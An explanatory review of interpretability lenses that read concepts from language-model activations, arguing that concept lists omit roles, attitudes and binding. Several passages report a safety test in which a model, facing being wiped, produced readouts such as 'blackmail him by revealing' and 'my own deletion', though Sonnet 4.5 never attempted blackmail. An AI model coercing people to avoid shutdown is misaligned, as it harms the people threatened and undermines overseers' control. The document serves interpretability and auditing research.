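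*Template lens* (ec75hash, 2026), an open reimplementation for Qwen3.6-27B, compared the two kinds of vector for single-token words and found a median cosine similarity of 0.115. Random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions would typically score about 0.014, so the vectors are clearly related but far from the same. Small samples may explain some of the difference between them. The comparison used five words, and the fit used 624 passages, too few to estimate a 5,120-dimensional covariance matrix, so $\lambda$ must have determined much of the whitening.

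### Accuracy by word length

Gurnee and colleagues tested the template lens on 126 prompts that each require an unstated intermediate concept of one to four tokens. They counted how often the concept appeared in the top ten. This rate stayed roughly constant for the template lens as the concepts grew longer, but not for the J-lens. In the blackmail transcript, the template lens showed "blackmail" in full.

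The team also tried swaps on 112 pairs of concepts, 53 single-token and 59 longer, and checked whether the answer changed to match the new concept. Again, J-lens swaps succeeded much less often on the longer concepts, while template swaps showed no such drop. The Tchaikovsky and Beethoven swap also worked in reverse, changing the answer from "German" to "Russian" on a prompt about Beethoven.

The two lenses perform similarly on single-token concepts. On the new prompts, the template lens was slightly worse at readouts and somewhat better at swaps. On the original 50 two-hop prompts, it was better at readouts and worse at swaps.

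The Qwen reimplementation found the same difference between the lenses using twelve words and new passages that led up to them:

| Tokens in the word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens: correct word ranked first | 100% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| J-lens: first token in the top ten | 92% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the template lens chose among 12 words and the J-lens among 248,320 tokens. The last two columns are based on two words each. The passages also resembled the ones used to build the templates, so this is an easier test than finding a concept the model merely infers. When the same developer used a larger panel of 175 words, many of them near-synonyms for kinds of deception, the correct word came first in 31 percent of cases and the correct group of words, such as deception or honesty, in 65 percent.

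The swap results have not carried over well to open models. The reimplementation used a cruder edit, which added the difference between two words' mean activations. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the birthplace of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russia to Germany, but the reverse edit only made the model bring up Tchaikovsky's music. Gong and colleagues built their own template lens for five open models as a baseline for their method. They counted a swap as clean if the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it. Template swaps were clean in 1.4 to 9.8 percent of trials, compared with 15.7 to 59.4 percent for swaps using their own vectors. Baselines are rarely tuned as much as the method being tested, but the gap is large.

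### Faults of the template lens

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer in early layers, before the model has computed it. The cause is probably similar, since both methods learn from whatever accompanies an output, and the passages that precede a word have much more in common than that word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest adding causal measurements to the fit, which would bring the template lens closer to the J-lens.

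The extended readout is also an unreliable guide to the next word. When the model's next word was on the list, it appeared in the top ten final-layer readouts only 67 percent of the time. A few words appeared near the top in a large share of transcripts where they had no apparent relevance. Removing them from the list helped, but the cause remains unexplained. Ambiguity was also a problem in the Qwen reimplementation, where the template for "bluff", meant in the sense of deceiving someone, responded to "cliff".

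The most serious restriction is that someone must choose the vocabulary in advance. Each word takes a few hundred forward passes, so a full list takes several million. Gong and colleagues gave their version 38,400 concepts, but the list contained only 25.7 percent of the concepts in their test prompts. The template lens placed the correct concept in the top ten in 20 to 24 percent of cases, close to the maximum its list allowed. When they added the missing concepts, the rate rose to between 68 and 81 percent.

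Researchers can extend the list by hand. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, another release for Qwen3.6-27B, adds 557 phrases to a base of 13,174 entries, including "what this means". There is evidence that models represent something like this phrase. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence". The J-lens showed them on ambiguous text such as puns, crossword clues and lines of verse that at first read like prose. When the reviewer's team steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised wordplay less often. It missed the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", for instance, and replied with praise for eggs. The team calls the finding preliminary, and steering can damage a model in other ways. If the finding holds up, an English-only vocabulary would have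 missed this concept, and few people would have thought to add it by hand.

Representing one concept by several tokens' vectors takes less compute. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* does this for models that process images, and found that larger sets generally made interventions more effective. But a set, like a sum or an average, ignores the order of the tokens.

### The oracle lens

The oracle lens removes the fixed list by training two models. Gurnee and colleagues trained both for reading Claude Haiku 4.5. The first, the reconstructor, takes a phrase and returns a vector. It learns from template vectors so that it can produce a plausible template for a phrase that nobody has written passages for. The team then freezes the reconstructor.

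The second model, the oracle, takes an activation and writes a list of short phrases. To score the list, the team passes each phrase $p_k$ through the reconstructor $r$ and looks for the nonnegative weights that bring the sum of the vectors closest to the activation:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_K \,\ge\, 0}\; \Big\| h - \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\, r(p_k) \Big\|^2$$

Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle for lists that reconstruct more of the activation. The list is scored as a whole, so a second phrase that means the same as the first adds almost nothing to the score. Nonnegative weights keep the list readable, since no phrase can be subtracted. To read a new activation, the team samples phrases from the oracle, converts them to vectors and fits the weights again.

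After training, the phrases explained an average of 31 percent of the variance at positions in the assistant's turns of conversations left out of training. The variance was measured in whitened coordinates so that a few high-variance directions could not dominate. Some of the remaining 69 percent may be processing that has no natural expression in words, but the figure alone does not distinguish that from content the oracle missed.

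Open versions for Qwen3.6-27B have reached lower figures. The models in *Oracle Lens* (agu18dec, 2026) learned to imitate example phrase lists and explained 15 to 19 percent, although lists of the same length could have explained 48 percent. Doubling the training data from 100,000 to 200,000 examples did not help. In a later release, *Oracle Lens (AO)*, reinforcement learning raised the share from 12.0 to 15.5 percent on that release's own measure.

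The readouts are easier to interpret than lists of tokens. The team read ten four-token phrases from Haiku at the start of a user's follow-up message about a dangerous dose of acetaminophen, before the assistant had replied. The phrases included "this dosage be toxic" and "and that's dangerous!". In the blackmail transcript, the readout at the word "as" in an email's sign-off included "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". Just before the return statement of a faulty function, the readout included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed", which describe the bug and the resulting error.

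At most positions, the phrases are predictions of the text to come. At full stops, line breaks and other boundaries, they are more often comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, the oracle produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while Haiku's own continuation from that point was "2 hours ago". Nothing in the training treats boundaries differently, so Gurnee and colleagues presume that the activations themselves differ there. The examples show what the oracle can produce, but they don't show how often its phrases are right, because the team selected them and, for two of the nine published prompts, showed the best of five attempts.

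A model trained to describe activations can make up details. Gurnee and colleagues expect the oracle to do this less than a natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of models trained together to describe and reconstruct activations. They reason that the oracle's reconstructor is frozen, so it cannot adapt to details the oracle makes up. They have not tested this directly. The oracle reconstructs activations considerably less accurately than the autoencoder does.

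### Proposing candidates for each prompt

In August 2026, Gong and colleagues introduced the Concept Lens, which needs neither a fixed list nor a trained oracle. It takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible openings and has the model under study complete them, given the original prompt, to produce candidates such as "black hole". To get a vector for a candidate, the researchers ask the model to remember the concept and then have it read "The capital of France is Paris." They average its activations over that sentence and subtract the part common to all concepts. Since the sentence is unrelated to black holes, what remains should come from the instruction to remember that concept. The J-lens matrices then map the vector to the layer of interest, where it competes with ordinary tokens.

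The hidden concept reached the top ten in an average of 36.6 percent of cases across five models, each tested on 2,400 prompts. With the R-lens instead of the J-lens, the figure was 54.5 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for the rebuilt template lens. The vectors also contain information about more than a concept's first token. In a test with 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, the vectors identified the right concept for both prompts in 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model.

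Because the model has the prompt in its context when it proposes candidates, the Concept Lens's results might come from the text rather than the activation. Gong and colleagues tested this by keeping the candidates fixed and substituting the activation from a prompt about a different concept. The correct concept then ranked among the top ten candidates in 1 to 11 percent of cases, down from 61 to 88 percent, so the score depends on the activation.

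A second comparison shows how easily the hidden concepts can be inferred from the text. The researchers ranked candidates by how likely the model was to write them after the prompt, using only cases where the correct concept was among the candidates. This ranking placed the correct concept in the top ten 71 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 85 to 98 percent for the vectors. Qwen3.6-27B even proposed the correct concept more often without the lens's openings (62 percent of cases) than with them (43 percent). Because the prompts were written to imply their hidden concepts, the benchmark rarely tests for thoughts that the text does not suggest.

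Gong and colleagues also compared how much compute the methods need on Qwen3.6-27B, assuming a J-lens is already available. An A100-hour is one hour on an A100, a common data-centre chip.

| Method | What it can name | Preparation | Layers covered | Typical time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens | Words on a fixed list | 20–30 A100-hours, plus $1,500–2,000 for writing passages | 52 | 0.56 s |
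| Oracle lens | Any short phrase | 2,000–4,000 A100-hours (estimate) | 1 | 5.1 s |
| Concept Lens | Phrases the model proposes from the prompt | 0.05–0.1 A100-hours | 52 | 4.4 s |

The oracle lens takes so many resources to prepare that it is only worthwhile for a team that will use it heavily on one model. The Concept Lens is more practical for a quick look at a new model, but only if the model would generate the concept as a candidate.

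### What a phrase adds

A phrase can express a relation between concepts that separate words leave unclear. The tokens "affair", "expose" and "leverage" could describe a newspaper investigation as well as a threat. When Gurnee and colleagues let the oracle use 16 tokens, one phrase it produced was "blackmail or expose his personal life to make him change his behavior", which includes the purpose of the threat. Gong and colleagues gave a model two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. The model named Noor as the youngest both times, but the readout favoured "youngest person" for the consistent version and shifted towards "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one.

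There are too many phrases like these to list in advance. Only 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs give about 100 million combinations of subject, verb and object, and the template lens would need a few hundred passages for each. Capturing relations therefore requires a method that generates its own phrases.

Even then, a list of phrases doesn't show how the phrases relate to each other. The oracle lens rebuilds an activation as a sum of phrase vectors, and their order doesn't affect the sum. The blackmail readout has one phrase about exposing an affair and another about leverage, but the reader has to work out that the affair is the source of the leverage. A phrase's vector may also not capture who does what, since *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) could decode roles from full activations but not from their J-space component.

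*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) tested how well an open oracle lens reads out relations in computer code. Qwen3.6-27B read short programs containing bugs that it could explain when asked but rarely or never mentioned on its own. The lens produced ten readouts from a single activation at the end of each file. In one program, a shop ships more items than it has, and its stock falls to −2. Nine of the ten readouts gave a negative result, although the code contained no negative number. Readouts from corrected versions of the programs almost never gave false alarms.

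Another program charged shipping to members and to customers with large orders, the people who should have had it free. The readouts mentioned shipping costs and discounts, but none indicated that the fee was charged to the wrong customers. Across the test, no readout explained why a program was wrong. The lens often showed that a result was negative or a list was empty, which a short code comment can express. It failed on errors where the pieces of a program were correct but connected wrongly.

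Later training may have improved this. On a benchmark graded by a strict judge, the Qwen oracle trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.88 for ordinary associations, 0.85 for associations that depend on roles, and 0.60 for combinations of conditions. The release doesn't describe the individual questions, so a high score could still come from phrases that name the right participants without getting their roles right.

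## Why a list of concepts does not determine a thought

For the program that charged shipping to the wrong customers, the oracle lens produced phrases about the right topics, shipping costs and discounts, but they did not identify who was wrongly paying. More words would not necessarily have helped, because even a complete list of the concepts in a thought leaves open different ways of fitting them together.

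### The argument

The argument is short:

1. A readout returns a set of concepts, with a score for each.
2. Different thoughts can produce the same concepts with the same scores.
3. Therefore the readout does not determine the thought.

Every token lens returns a list of tokens by construction, and one example is enough to show that a list of concepts does not determine a thought. Suppose a network represents dog as (2, 1, 0), man as (1, 2, 0) and bit as (0, 0, 2), and represents an event by adding these vectors. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are then both represented as (3, 3, 2), because addition ignores order. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

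They also describe how a single vector can keep the order. The network passes the two parts $x$ and $y$ through different fixed matrices before adding them:

$$r = Ax + By$$

In the toy case, let $A$ leave the biter's vector unchanged, and let $B$ swap the last two coordinates of the vector of whoever is bitten. We add the verb's vector as before. The scores below are inner products with the three original word vectors.

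| | "The dog bit the man" | "The man bit the dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 3, 2) | (3, 3, 2) |
| Scores for dog, man, bit | 9, 9, 4 | 9, 9, 4 |
| Sum with the bitten party marked | (3, 1, 4) | (3, 2, 3) |
| Scores for dog, man, bit | 7, 5, 8 | 8, 7, 6 |

The marked sums differ, so a later layer could work out who did the biting. Someone reading the list could not, because it contains the same three words both times, with "dog" above "man". The scores change, but a high score for "dog" could mean that the dog was the biter or just that the text is mostly about dogs.

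Wattenberg and Viégas show that the parts can be read back if the matrices are random and orthogonal and the concept vectors barely overlap. Reading them back requires a separate direction for "man, as the one bitten", but the J-lens has only one direction for "man".

Swaps have a related limit. In the plain sum, "dog" and "man" each have a coefficient of 1, so swapping the coefficients leaves the activation unchanged. A swap at every position might still reverse the sentence, because it would change the activations at the words "dog" and "man" separately. But where a model represents both concepts equally strongly in one activation, swapping them there cannot test which has which role.

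People reading a list also use background knowledge, which often leads them to the right thought. Suppose dogs bite men 99 times for every time a man bites a dog. Both events produce the same list, so seeing the list leaves the odds at 99 to 1. Guessing the more plausible thought is usually right but fails on unusual thoughts, which are often the ones an auditor is looking for.

### What can be missing

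A list of concepts leaves out more than who did what to whom. The thoughts in each row below share their main concepts, but a simple question has a different answer for each.

| Missing structure | Thoughts with the same concepts | Question that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The dog bit the man. / The man bit the dog. | Who needs a bandage? |
| Attribute binding | A red square and a blue circle. / A blue square and a red circle. | What colour is the square? |
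| Negation | The door is locked and the alarm is not on. / The door is not locked and the alarm is on. | Is the door locked? |
| Quantifier scope | There is one file that every auditor read. / Every auditor read one file, perhaps a different one each. | Did they all read the same file? |
| Attitude | The model believes the server is down. / It wants the server to be down. / It is only considering the possibility. | Will it try to keep the server down? |

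In the negation row, both thoughts contain "not" once, so a reader who sees the word in the readout still has to know what it applies to. Quantifier scope is similar. If $R(x, y)$ means that auditor $x$ read file $y$, the two thoughts are $\exists y\,\forall x\,R(x,y)$ and $\forall x\,\exists y\,R(x,y)$, which contain the same symbols in a different order.

Even a short list of concepts can fit many thoughts. "Dog", "man" and "bite" can form twelve, given two ways to assign the roles, the presence or absence of negation, and three attitudes. Five shapes and five colours can be paired one-to-one in 120 ways.

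Attitude matters most for safety, and several experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show that it is hard to read from a list. In one, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout contained "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". So a readout can include words for an attitude, but they are separate entries in the list, and the reader has to connect them to the fruit.

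The team also told models to ignore a concept. The concept appeared in the readout most often when models were told to think about it, less often when they were told to ignore it, and almost never when they were given no instruction. A list containing "orange" could therefore come from a model told to think about oranges or from one told to ignore them.

In the blackmail test, the readout just before Sonnet 4.5 began its reply included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model was considering coercion. But it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs on six versions of the scenario. The words would fit a model that plans blackmail, one that considers it and decides against it, or one that notices that the scenario encourages it.

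Sometimes a readout distinguishes the option a model chooses from one that is merely available. In another test, the model read a history of choices between A and B, including whether the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat its last choice or switch. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the readout, and swapping the two strategies flipped the model's answer. The list was informative here because the model had dropped the strategy it was not going to use. In the blackmail scenario, by contrast, the words for coercion stayed in the readout even though the model did not act on them.

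### An older debate about brains and networks

Neuroscientists and philosophers found this problem long before single-word readouts of language models existed. In a common theory of the brain, each cell stands for one feature and fires when that feature is present. The cells for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" fire for a red square next to a blue circle, and the same cells fire for a blue square next to a red circle. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) traced the difficulties of this kind of theory to one deficiency, the lack of a way to express relations between active cells, such as the fact that two of them represent parts of the same object. He proposed that connections between cells switch on and off rapidly according to correlations in the timing of the cells' signals.

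In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a related objection to connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. They argued that thoughts need sentence-like structure. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* quotes their condition that the content of a complex representation must depend on both what its parts mean and how they are arranged. "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" have the same parts, so the difference in meaning must come from the arrangement.

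One of their main arguments concerned systematicity, the fact that people who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. A system that builds thoughts from reusable parts has this ability automatically, while a network of associations might learn one thought without the other. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma in which a network either cannot explain systematicity, and so is an inadequate theory of the mind, or explains it by implementing a sentence-like code, and so is no alternative to the theory that thought has such a code.

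Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Language models have since strengthened that reply. They can correctly answer who was bitten in either sentence about the dog and the man, which requires representing roles somehow. A token list is a set of active items with no relations between them, so the old criticisms apply more clearly to the readout than to the network.

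### Chalmers on reading propositions

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, such as "election" or "Golden Gate Bridge", from propositional interpretability, which identifies its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument.

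The philosopher Chalmers argues that safety researchers need to know both what proposition a system represents and its attitude toward that proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The same proposition can also come with different attitudes. A system may represent that lenders often deny loans to a certain group because it believes this happens or because it aims to bring it about.

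Chalmers proposes a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes, as a long-term goal. A simple log for a chess program would start with the goal of winning. The next entry might be a judgement, held with 80 percent confidence, that a particular queen move will win. The goal of making that move would follow, and then the move itself. The philosopher David Lewis suggested a format for such entries in 1974, consisting of the attitude, its strength, the time and a sentence expressing the proposition.

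A J-lens readout at every token shows some of the concepts in a thought and when they appear, but not the sentence they form or the model's attitude toward it, such as belief or doubt. Its scores are also not degrees of belief. A probability of 93 percent for "spider" doesn't mean the model is 93 percent sure the animal is a spider.

No log could be complete, because a system that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and dormant ones in the weights. Chalmers would also like a log to show reasons by linking earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce.

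One objection is that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers answers by using broader notions that don't require a mind. A thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target, and this is enough to explain what it does.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a more troubling objection. It draws on the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who argued that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might fit all the evidence about a person equally well. If the same is true of AI systems, there may be no unique log to recover, and a log's contents will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract leaves two ways to avoid this conclusion, either by finding stricter constraints on interpretation or by rejecting the view that interpretation fixes the content of a thought.

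Quine and Davidson were concerned with cases that remain open after all the evidence is in, but more evidence would usually settle the questions a list leaves open. For example, asking who needs a bandage is enough to tell whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. Even if some interpretations of a model can never be ruled out, a readout should still distinguish thoughts that lead to different answers.

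### Many words for one idea

So far we have treated each listed word as a separate concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested this assumption with lists of 80 comma-separated words. At each comma, they counted how many of the words were in the J-lens readout. A word counted if it ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer, so the total could be well above 25.

When the words in the list were unrelated, the readout held only about six of the words already read, however long the list became, because older words dropped out. Any single layer held only one or two. When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after the model had read only the first few, including words it had not yet read.

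The model could not have been remembering words it had never seen. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it was representing the category, and that the J-lens shows a category as the collection of its members. Dozens of animal names in a readout may therefore express the single idea "animals". If "whale" appears after the model has read only "shark", the model isn't necessarily thinking about whales in particular.

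Tests that changed the category support this interpretation. When the team continued a list of eight animals with colours, the readout consisted mostly of colours after a single colour word. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared in the readout at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next block. Words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them if the category remained the same, so they disappeared because the topic changed rather than because time had passed.

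*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts, two of which discuss how to count ideas. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache agree that 25 active vectors is too high a count of ideas, and suggest that the contents may be best understood as a single "state of mind".

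Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, point out that the count can also be too low because it leaves out concepts without their own token vector. They agree that the count can include redundant vectors, since "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" can all have separate vectors for the same meaning.

Redundancy can make a list easier to interpret. When "shark" appears with "whale" and "fish", those words show that it means the animal and not a moneylender. If several words express one idea, the reader also has fewer ideas to relate to each other. But the reader first has to work out which words belong together, and even five words can be grouped in 52 ways.

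A model can also represent more than one concept at the same token position. Gurnee and colleagues found that models could do this when told to think about two concepts at once, although they had difficulty solving a multi-step sum while holding another concept. A readout at such a position mixes the words for both concepts without marking which words belong to which.

### Whether order restores the structure

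A defender of the J-lens could reply that nobody has to rely on a single list. The lens gives one for every layer and position, and the order in which concepts appear might show how they are related.

The best evidence for this comes from an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Gurnee and colleagues had used for swaps on Sonnet 4.5 and then gave to Claude Opus 4.5. They tracked the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, through the layers. None of the three appeared in roughly the first third of the network, and then all three rose in the ranking together. They separated about 71 percent of the way through. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight percent of the network's depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Interventions showed that each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens displayed it.

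Butlin and colleagues count this trace as evidence that earlier contents of the workspace shape later ones, which reasoning requires. Neel Nanda, who wrote the commissioned review, found it particularly convincing. The same bands of layers appeared when the team estimated the number directions from average differences in activations, without using the J-lens. But Nanda's arithmetic tests on Qwen failed, so it is unclear how widely such traces occur.

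Order adds information, but it doesn't show which operations the model used. A model that worked through (14 + 7) + 21 + 7 step by step would produce the same trace of 21, 42 and 49, although it would add 21 to 21 where the published calculation doubles it. People can read the published trace as a calculation because they can see the problem in the prompt. Nanda draws a similar distinction between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithm, and says that the J-lens mainly finds the variables.

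Sometimes the readout also includes a word for the operation, as when "doubled" appeared while Sonnet 4.5 was working on the same problem. With numbers, this can be enough to work out which one was doubled, because 21 and 42 are the only pair among 21, 42 and 49 in which one number is twice the other. Arithmetic is unusual in that facts about numbers rule out the wrong arrangements. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bites" doesn't show who bit whom, because either could have bitten the other.

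Order across positions has a different weakness, which is that it only reproduces the order of the text. The readout may contain "dog" at the word "dog" and "man" at the word "man", but "the dog bit the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog" describe the same event in opposite orders. Someone who has the text can work out the roles without a lens. The lens is more valuable when a model infers something the text never states, and in that case the relevant words may all appear at one position, such as the last one before the answer.

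### Whether the model has more than a bag of concepts

An activation may sometimes contain only "dog", "man" and "bit", as in the plain sum, and then the list leaves nothing out. The model might keep the roles at other positions and look them up when needed. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss representations in which a relation can be found only by comparing the vectors at two tokens. If a model stores who bit whom this way, no readout of a single activation will recover it, whether the readout produces words or full sentences.

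Even if this is true, the list doesn't fully describe the model's thought, because the model still distinguishes the two events. But it does affect where researchers should look for the missing structure. Dawlah and colleagues could decode roles from full activations but not from the J-space component, so in at least some cases the activation contains structure that the list omits.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a model can use information without the word for it appearing in the readout. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When they asked for the part of speech instead, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. A concept's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that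 the model doesn't represent it, and the same could be true of roles.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the bag of concepts as a first approximation. They think it plausible that models combine workspace concepts into relations or give them roles that the J-lens doesn't show. Dehaene and Naccache see a possible hint of this in the lens scores, which tend to be sharply peaked on a few tokens. They believe that human thought uses symbols and grammars, and a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols should produce such peaks. But the peaks are evidence only that the items are discrete, and a list of discrete items such as "dog", "bit" and "man" doesn't show who bit whom.

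Butlin and colleagues suggest that the model's true workspace might contain separate representations for a dog as agent (the one acting) and a dog as patient (the one acted upon). A lens with separate vectors for each role would distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because "dog as agent" and "man as patient" fit only the first.

A vocabulary with roles would show who acted and who was acted upon, but not always which participants belong to which event. Suppose a dog bit a man and the man chased a cat. The agents are the dog and the man, the patients are the man and the cat, and the actions are biting and chasing. All three sets are the same if the man bit the cat and the dog chased the man.

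## How models link concepts to roles, and probes that read the links

To keep such events apart, a model has to mark each participant's role and which participants belong together. Researchers have proposed several ways a network could do this and have found some of them in language models, mostly by changing activations and checking whether the answers change as predicted. Several of these mechanisms store a link in a form that has no meaning as a word.

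### Roles inside a single activation

The simplest proposal adds a role vector to the vector of each concept. Suppose $a$ marks the one acting and $p$ the one acted upon. If the model then adds everything up in one activation, the pairing disappears:

$$(\text{dog} + a) + (\text{man} + p) = (\text{man} + a) + (\text{dog} + p)$$

Adding role vectors therefore helps only if "dog" and "man" stay at separate token positions. A single activation can keep the roles only if each role changes its concept's vector, as the matrices did in the earlier example.

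In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying the vectors instead. The tensor product of a concept and a role multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a table of numbers. Take dog as (2, 1, 0) and man as (1, 2, 0) again, and let the roles be $a = (1, 1)$ and $p = (1, -1)$. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "the dog bit the man" becomes

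$$\text{dog}\otimes a + \text{man}\otimes p = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2\\ 1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ 2 & -2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 3 & -1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

and "the man bit the dog" becomes

$$\text{man}\otimes a + \text{dog}\otimes p = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1\\ 3 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is the sum of dog and man in both tables, so only the second column differs. Multiplying a table by $a$ recovers the biter, giving (4, 2, 0), or twice dog, for the first sentence and (2, 4, 0), or twice man, for the second. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles.

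The drawback, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out, is that binding two vectors of length $n$ this way takes $n^2$ numbers, or about 26 million for a model with 5,120 numbers per activation. Later proposals compress the table back to $n$ numbers, which introduces some error when reading it. The evidence that trained networks do anything similar is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas's survey cites signs of tensor-like structure in recurrent networks (an older design for processing text), but also a largely negative study of CLIP (a model that matches images with captions).

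### Shared identifiers

Language models turn out to use addition after all, but at separate tokens. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that place each person in the capital of a country, for example Alice in that of France and Bob in that of Thailand. They proposed that the model attaches one abstract identifier to both Alice and France and a different one to both Bob and Thailand. The activations at the $k$-th name and the $k$-th country are then

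$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ encodes the word and $b$ the identifier. Asked which city Bob lives in, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

We can't observe $b$ on its own, but we can easily estimate the difference between two identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the first country and at the second country over 500 texts, then subtracted one average from the other, so that the effects of the particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows LLaMA-30b's accuracy, judged against the original text.

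| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swap both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The double swap is the most convincing result because it restored the right answers. If the single swaps had merely damaged the activations, a second swap would have made the answers worse.

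The identifiers also seem to work across tasks. In texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the identifiers with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.80 with identifiers from sentences about favourite foods and 0.71 with identifiers from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 with identifiers from the same task and 0.33 for guessing. The swaps also worked on texts that linked a name, a country and a hobby. Every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families used identifiers, and the interventions worked better in larger models.

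Multiple-choice questions were an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, a list in which the letters A and C stood for "Positive" and "Negative". They copied in activations from a list with the letters swapped, but only for the end of the option, "ative", and the space after it. This almost completely reversed the answers. Identifiers could not have had this effect, because the options had the same identifiers in both lists. The model had apparently stored the letter with the option.

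A shared identifier shows that two things belong together, but not how they are related. In these texts, the kinds of word are enough to infer the relation, since people live in countries. None of the tasks included a relation like biting, in which either participant could be the biter or the one bitten.

### Following a pointer

Matching identifiers is one step in a longer procedure, which Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced through Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. They call the procedure a lookback:

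1. The model gives each character, container and drink an identifier for its order of mention, first or second.
2. At the token for each drink, it stores copies of the identifiers of the character and container that go with it. These copies serve as an address.
3. When the question arrives, it puts copies of the identifiers for the character and container in question at the last token. These serve as a pointer.
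4. Attention matches the pointer to an address and brings back the drink's own identifier, such as "second drink".
5. That identifier acts as a new pointer, which fetches the drink itself.

One experiment separates the last two steps. In the original story the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses other drinks, so the right answer is the first drink, tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token from the second story into the first. Copying it from after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the activation evidently contained something like "the first drink" rather than the name of a drink. A readout there could not show the answer, even with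 a better vocabulary, because the model had not yet retrieved it.

Some links depend on activations at two places in the text. When the story included a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the team replaced activations to make the model treat Carla's actions as seen or unseen. Replacing only the activations at that sentence worked at layers 10 to 23, and replacing only those at the later tokens worked from layer 31. Between these ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. The team explains this as a pointer and an address that must match, so replacing only one breaks the link, and no single activation contains the match.

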